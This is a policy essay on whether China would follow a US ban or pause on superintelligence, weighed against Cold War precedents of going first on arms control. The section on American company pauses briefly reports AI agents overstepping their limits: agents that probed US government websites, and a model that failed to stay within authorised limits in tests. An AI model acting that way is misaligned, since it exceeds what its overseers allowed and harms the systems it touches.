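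The understanding about military decisions is more specific. It comes from a television interview Bessent gave on 20 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put it in writing after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do, including whether it is enough for an officer to approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

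Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Both countries could observe it and still race to build a superintelligence. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, so China received a new restriction and an offer to cooperate on safety at almost the same time.

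The talks have gone furthest on risks that both countries can reduce without giving anything up. Scientists from both sides have found similar common ground. In April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent Chinese computer scientists, met Yoshua Bengio and others in London. They signed a statement asking governments to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that groups with limited skills might within a year acquire some of the hacking abilities of states. CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks, because no country can manage the most serious risks alone.

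Even these talks could go wrong. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, America sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The paper lists chip controls and China's access to American models among the questions the new dialogue has to settle. An American ban would give the negotiators a larger issue to discuss, when they have not yet shown that they can agree on even a minor measure and verify it.

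### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They warn that an American race could end in defeat, war or a loss of control over AI, and could provoke the Chinese effort that Americans fear. They want America to improve AI safety both by itself and with others, which is a broader recommendation than a unilateral ban. Two of them also wrote *Against Racing to AGI*.

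In a security dilemma, one country arms to protect itself, its rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. AI makes the problem worse because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Each government has to guess how powerful the other's systems are, and a frightened government will probably overestimate.

China's main domestic programme fits their view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). A government could meet those targets with cheap, reliable, ordinary models.

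Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, describes the situation very differently. Chow reports that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which says its Mythos model is getting nearer to AI that improves itself, the "holy grail" of the title. More recent statements support Chow. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

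Chinese researchers are also working on AI self-improvement. In September some of them proposed a scale of five levels, ending with systems that improve their own methods of improvement, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. The article also describes an experiment in which an automated system slightly raised a model's test scores over four cycles. The model had 30 billion parameters, roughly one per cent of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Peter Bentley of University College London doubted that such experiments point convincingly towards full self-improvement, since programs that improve through feedback are decades old.

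Chow and Rendall could both be right if Chinese companies are pursuing self-improving AI but the government has not made superintelligence a national goal. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. Companies could still develop dangerous systems without a government plan, as American companies may be doing.

It is hard to infer China's intentions from its spending, because chip controls limit how fast it could race even if it wanted to. A better sign of racing would be the government pooling chips in one national project, which would make little sense if it only wanted more AI in its factories.

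The army's ambitions are clearer. *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (Xing, 2026) is a commentary by Zhang Xicheng, republished from the Chinese military's newspaper on 25 November, six days after Xi met Trump. Zhang writes that armies that fall slightly behind in military AI will find it very hard to catch up, so China has no choice but to strive to be first. He discusses drones, targeting and command systems, not superintelligence. But much of that work could benefit from stronger general-purpose models, so the Chinese army would probably oppose a pause on such models more strongly than a ban limited to superintelligence.

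If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American ban on superintelligence is less risky than its opponents think, because China is less likely to build one in the meantime. The ban might also prevent a race from starting. However, their judgment covers only China's position so far. Chinese leaders may have shown little interest in racing partly because they expected to lose, and an American halt would improve their chances.

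### Whether China answered the American company pauses

American companies have already stopped some work for safety reasons, which is the closest thing so far to a test of whether China would follow. In August OpenAI said that after the attack on Hugging Face it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. It announced a wider pause in September, according to the Associated Press, after finding that its agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

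The nearest Chinese parallel is Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but Z.ai was finishing its own safety work, which is not the same as responding to OpenAI. Other Chinese models are also late, but Reuters' sources linked those delays to American chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, so the delays may not reflect a choice to be cautious.

The September answer from China's Foreign Ministry addressed calls for a general slowdown and came before OpenAI's wider pause. By November, Z.ai was talking about a model that would train itself. None of this looks like a response in kind, though a Chinese laboratory could have postponed a training run without telling anyone.

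Even a clear Chinese refusal to copy these pauses would be weak evidence of how China would respond to a law. OpenAI was fixing its own failures and did not ask Chinese companies to do the same. The August pause lasted two weeks, less than a tenth of Chinese laboratories' lag behind American ones. OpenAI's American rivals were free to continue, and OpenAI could restart whenever it was satisfied with its safeguards. A Chinese company that stopped in response would have taken a loss without receiving any promise in return.

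The pauses show that a leading company can halt large projects at short notice, and they make its warnings about danger somewhat more believable. But they provide almost no evidence about American policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, so Beijing might in principle have read a company's pause as a message from Washington. In late September, though, while OpenAI was holding back its most capable models, the president told reporters that America would not slow down.

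## What happened when one power gave up a weapon or technology first

No country has stopped frontier AI development by law, so the closest evidence about how a rival would respond comes from other technologies. Between 1958 and 1992, the United States and the Soviet Union several times gave up a weapon, a kind of test or a chemical before others agreed to do the same. The rival sometimes followed within days and sometimes carried on as before. In one case it signed a treaty and secretly broke it.

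A treaty that came after a gesture may have had other causes, so it matters what else was going on in each case.

### Osgood's proposal

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked equally threatening replies, and he wanted to run it in reverse. One side would take a series of conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement, and invite the other to respond. He called the strategy GRIT, usually expanded as Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces his six ground rules:

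- The initiator takes larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
- The steps cover several fields, such as science, trade and law as well as arms, and several parts of the world.
- The opponent cannot predict a step before its announcement.
- The initiator sincerely wants to reduce tension, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it did not.
- The initiator announces each step in public before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites a response of some kind.
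- The steps continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once.

Each step Osgood proposed had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). This was not unilateral disarmament, which Horowitz defines in *Unilateral Initiatives* as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment. Bidgood notes that by 1980 Osgood had ten criteria, which put much more emphasis than before on protecting the initiator if the other side took advantage.

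Bunn and Holloway's *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998) compares GRIT with two other ways of going first. Under GRIT, a government might take 50 warheads off its missiles, say that it plans to remove more, and invite its rival to do something similar. Under tit-for-tat, it would remove 50 and then wait to see what the rival did. Under conditional reciprocity, it would offer to remove 100 if the rival did the same. Of the nine Cold War initiatives they classify, five were conditional, including nearly all the successful ones before 1972. They think leaders prefer to set conditions because doing so protects them from criticism at home and makes the rival's response easier to predict. Private talks seem to have come before most of the successful conditional steps.

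The table compares eight first moves, including two that affected China.

| First move | Cost to the country that moved first | Whether others followed | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1958 | Small at first | America and Britain did within seven months, but the halt collapsed in 1961 | Yes, except for small underground tests |
| American halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Small, since underground tests continued | The Soviet Union signed a treaty within two months | Yes |
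| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Small, since nuclear weapons remained | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly broke it | No |
| American ban on most CFC aerosols, 1978 | Small, since substitutes were cheap | A few countries soon did, most after 1987 | Mostly |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | About 18 months without tests | America did not | Yes, except for small tests |
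| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Large | NATO did in part | Yes |
| American withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Small | The Soviet Union did within eight days | Only in part |
| American halt to nuclear tests, 1992 | Moderate | Russia had already stopped, and China stopped in 1996 | Yes, except for small tests |

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. The radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if the other powers kept testing. The timing suited the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests when the Americans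 were about to begin one.

President Eisenhower was already worried that the world saw Americans as warmongers, and the Soviet announcement put him under great pressure. He first joined Moscow in sponsoring a conference of scientists on how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. All three countries rushed to finish some last tests before that date.

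The halt in nuclear testing lasted nearly three years, but the negotiations for a permanent ban failed, mainly over inspections. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government suspected them of wanting to spy. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that the scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell an underground test from an earthquake.

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, citing France's first tests, which had begun in February 1960, as a justification. America followed within weeks, and in 1962 the four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. The rival had quickly joined this first major test halt, but the halt ended in a burst of testing. A Western AI halt could end in the same way if laboratories kept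 preparing for a restart. It could also fail if an American law left an allied laboratory in France or Britain free to continue, because that would give Beijing the excuse that France gave Moscow.

In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspections. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he offered one limited to atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from outside. He said that America would not conduct such tests as long as other states did not. He called this "no substitute for a formal binding treaty", but hoped it would help to achieve one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

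On 2 July Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dropped his demand for a total ban and accepted one that allowed underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

Kennedy's halt is the favourite example of people who think restraint invites restraint. The Belfer Center says it led directly to the treaty. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

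But Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them in his speech. The two leaders and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had laid the groundwork in secret messages. America had also proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so Khrushchev was accepting an old Western offer. ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with diplomats, describes it as the position the West had long favoured. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the change to Soviet weakness, arguing that the pressures that had led Moscow to put missiles in Cuba later led it to accept Kennedy's proposal. Harriman thought Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling.

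Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests can explain very little about why Khrushchev accepted a test ban, because neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962. Kennedy's conciliatory tone, after the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept an offer that had been open for years.

Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. The Belfer Center says he knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

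The United States also gave up less under the treaty than it appeared to. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Fallout decreased, but the country continued to develop new weapons.

The two governments then reduced military budgets and the production of nuclear material, and withdrew some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from Germany. This cooperation ended after Khrushchev fell from power and the war in Vietnam escalated. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought Washington had already begun to hesitate in the autumn of 1963, because the Soviet Union was making offers that America would have to answer. West Germany was objecting, and an American election was coming. A government that goes first may therefore receive offers from its rival faster than domestic politics allow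 it to respond.

### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of America's stockpile. He gave up little military strength, because the weapons were unpredictable and America could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Discouraging the technology also served America's interests, since poorer countries might one day use it as a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

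Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that summer. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. This looked like a clear success for acting first. Nixon's decision had at least removed an obstacle, since America could hardly have asked others to give up weapons it was still making.

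The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it through an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

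Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that America would give up biological weapons. They assumed the American programme had gone into hiding. America continued to research defences against germs, which the Biological Weapons Convention allowed, but this could look like cover for a secret weapons programme. A halt to AI development that exempted defensive work would invite the same suspicion.

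The case does not clearly count against Nixon's decision, though. The decision made sense even if the Soviet Union cheated, because a matching American arsenal would have done little to protect anyone from Soviet anthrax and would have brought its own risk of accidents. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence say the same of their proposal, but their argument also depends on nobody being able to control a superintelligence. Nixon needed only to believe that he could do without biological weapons, and he still had nuclear weapons to deter a country that kept biological ones.

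### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. America banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Consumers were already avoiding these cans, and companies could switch to pumps or other gases that often cost less.

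Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the main European producers did not. The European Community only limited production capacity and asked for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. Worldwide, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents eventually offset much of the fall in their use in sprays. The Montreal Protocol, which committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, came nine years after the American ban.

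Several things had changed by then. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 the American chemical company DuPont and other producers began to support international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise impose stricter rules on them alone. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries ten more years to comply.

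The 1978 ban on CFCs in spray cans probably helped by showing that an industry could manage without them in a major product, and by giving American producers a reason to want the same rules for their competitors. The second effect resembles how Tegmark expects national safety standards to be harmonised. An American AI company under a domestic ban might likewise lobby for a treaty that stopped its Chinese rivals. It might also lobby to repeal the ban. Repeal would be more attractive to it than it was to spray-can makers, because an AI company could not replace its main product so cheaply.

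A nine-year gap after the first ban did no great harm when the danger built up slowly and the ban cost little. If the West adopted AI prohibitions first, its AI companies would lose their lead long before nine years had passed.

### Gorbachev and Bush

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited America to join. President Reagan refused, because his administration wanted to test new weapons and doubted that it could detect Soviet cheating. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and let American scientists put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. America carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

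The 1963 treaty may have contributed to this failure. Kimball and Boese point out that it ended the most visible and offensive part of the arms race and so reduced public pressure for a total test ban. When Khrushchev stopped testing in 1958, people were afraid of fallout in their children's milk. By 1985 the tests were underground, and Reagan could refuse to stop them with less public opposition at home.

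A related Soviet initiative was more successful. In 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and Gorbachev continued a halt on testing them. Reagan's administration tested one anyway in 1985, but Congress then cut off funds for tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. Bunn and Holloway report that Congress kept some form of this restriction until 1995.

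Khrushchev's gesture in 1958 and Gorbachev's on satellites both got a response partly because American politicians and voters could press a reluctant president. China has no elected legislature that could cut off funds for its AI laboratories against the leadership's wishes, so an American gesture would have to persuade the leaders themselves.

The nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev, which Senator Sanders cites as a precedent, was a negotiated trade. NATO began deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe in 1983, and in 1987 the two leaders agreed to destroy all missiles of that type. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. Opponents of acting first could fairly cite the treaty to support the leverage argument, since the Americans had missiles to trade. But it also shows that countries that deeply distrust each other can still agree to a treaty with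 inspections.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. This was the boldest unconditional step in these cases, and it went further than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. America's top military officer said that if Gorbachev carried it out, the threat of a surprise attack on Western Europe would go away.

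NATO responded by agreeing to discuss limits on combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and by giving up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany. The two alliances signed a treaty on conventional forces in 1990. Bunn and Holloway think the troop cuts had more important long-term results than any other initiative they studied, and they count the cuts as GRIT.

Soviet generals complained that the West had given too little in return for Gorbachev's troop cuts, and particularly that it had refused to cut its navies. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and many of the officials who blamed Gorbachev supported a coup against him in August 1991. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its economic and national troubles contributed far more to the collapse than the troop cuts did, but a Chinese or American official who cares mainly about national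 power would not find this example encouraging.

After the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, President George H. W. Bush worried that Moscow might lose control of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread around the Soviet republics. On 27 September he announced that America would withdraw its own nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and depth charges from other countries and from ships, and dismantle more than 3,000 of them. He invited Gorbachev to do something similar but did not make the American withdrawal depend on it. Eight days later Gorbachev announced cuts that went further, with more than 10,000 weapons expected to move to central storage.

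This case worked faster than any other here, but it would be hard to repeat. Both leaders feared the same thing, and Soviet forces had already begun to bring weapons home from the republics. Bush could reverse the withdrawal if Moscow did not respond, and as commander-in-chief he did not need the Senate's approval. The weapons had also lost most of their purpose, since many were there to stop an invasion of West Germany.

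According to the Carnegie Endowment (2000), the two sides did not agree on standards for carrying out the withdrawals or negotiate any monitoring of them. Carnegie also asks whether unilateral action would be enough for strategic weapons, which threaten the United States most directly. In 1998, negotiators still had no comprehensive way to check how many warheads Russia had dismantled (Bunn and Holloway 1998).

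### How China responded

Kennedy hoped that the 1963 test ban treaty would pressure China to abandon its nuclear programme. He had also told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The Chinese government saw the talks as directed against it, refused to sign, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. It went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980, despite Soviet and American restraint. In 1963 China was at the start of its programme, and the treaty would have kept it there, much as an early AI treaty would keep Chinese laboratories in second place.

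The American halt to nuclear testing in the 1990s is a closer comparison. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, and the United States stopped after a test in September 1992. A law enacted the following month allowed only tests of the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and banned those too from September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The military chiefs would not pay for the permitted tests, and President Clinton extended the halt.

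China tested seven more times. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, announced the same day that it would stop, and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September along with the other four recognised nuclear powers. In Bunn and Holloway's account, Gorbachev began the halt in testing, Congress continued it, and China and France eventually joined.

Advocates of acting first can point out that China did stop testing, and that its seven tests did not threaten America's position. Opponents can reply that China stopped when it was ready. It seems to have used those years to finish work on smaller warheads, and it wanted to join a treaty that most other governments supported. The American halt was probably necessary for that treaty, since China was unlikely to agree to stop while America continued, but it did not make China stop immediately. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

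America could wait for China to stop nuclear testing because it had conducted more than 1,000 tests, while China had conducted only 45 by the time it stopped. China stopped in 1996, 46 months after the last American test. By the earlier estimate, Chinese AI laboratories would need nine to twelve months to catch up after a Western halt. If China took as long to follow that halt as it took to stop testing, it would act about three years too late to preserve any American lead.

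China joined the Montreal Protocol on CFCs in 1991, after richer countries agreed to create a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. The government evidently thought the agreement worth enforcing, but outside scientists were also measuring the air.

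### Which features AI shares

The easiest weapons to give up had little military value. The United States did not need the biological weapons Nixon renounced or the nuclear artillery Bush withdrew. Current AI models are much more useful than either, and their value to armies and spies is rising. A pause on frontier development is therefore more like a total test ban, which soldiers and weapons scientists resisted for decades, than like most of the successes.

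A ban on superintelligence looks more like the agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. America and the Soviet Union made identical declarations supporting a United Nations resolution on this in 1963, and a treaty followed in 1967. Neither had to dismantle anything, and ordinary missiles could already deliver the warheads. Governments would accept a superintelligence ban as easily only if they thought superintelligence was also unnecessary, or too dangerous to want.

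Other countries could check Kennedy's test ban more easily than Nixon's germ weapons treaty, because an atmospheric explosion leaves detectable fallout, while a vaccine factory can hide a weapons laboratory. AI falls somewhere between the two. A very large data centre is difficult to hide because of its power supply and cooling, but satellite images cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Outsiders could therefore check a moratorium on new data centres more easily than a pause on training. Research into better algorithms would be hardest to check because it leaves hardly any physical trace.

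The countries that moved first also usually had a margin of safety. America had far more nuclear experience than China in 1992, and in 1991 its rival, the Soviet Union, was collapsing. Gorbachev had no such margin in 1988, but he badly needed to spend less on his army. American AI laboratories are perhaps six to nine months ahead of China's and make more money from their models every year. The American government therefore has neither the long lead it had in nuclear testing nor the Soviet government's financial reason to stop.

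Substitutes made many of these steps bearable. Companies had other gases for their spray cans, and weapons scientists moved their tests underground after 1963 and relied more on computer simulation after 1992. During an AI pause, companies could fall back on existing models and specialised tools, though these would suit consumers better than armies.

Some writers on AI use this history to support agreements more than acting first. Gan compares an AI pause with limits on strategic nuclear arms, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris climate agreement, and notes that each relied on terms the parties could check. Gan thinks cooperation should be easier between two leading AI powers because the stake is large and the players are few, but concludes that a country that holds back alone is left exposed.

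Gan cites research suggesting that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can endanger the other. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. An inspector at an AI laboratory might learn how it trains its models or where it keeps them, which would help rival companies as well as rival states.

Patell and Guest find one encouraging precedent in the Cold War, when America sometimes designed its nuclear forces to maintain stability rather than to win a war. But they have doubts about reassuring a rival once AI has shifted the balance of power. Bidgood quotes a similar objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival which reciprocates on small matters will stay trustworthy when the stakes are higher.

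The Sanders–Casar bill meets only some of Osgood's conditions. It would be public and would last long enough for China to respond, and it would require the government to seek agreements. But it would stop all the largest training runs at once, whereas Osgood proposed starting with smaller risks and increasing them as the other side reciprocated. Its export controls would also do little to reduce tension.

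Osgood's method would suit a more gradual policy. America might first open one large data centre to Chinese inspectors, with its commercial secrets protected, and invite China to do the same. It could then stop training runs above a very high threshold for three months, and extend the halt or lower the threshold if China did something comparable. This would put much less of the American lead at risk, but it would also leave American laboratories working on dangerous systems for longer, which those who want to act first are trying to prevent.
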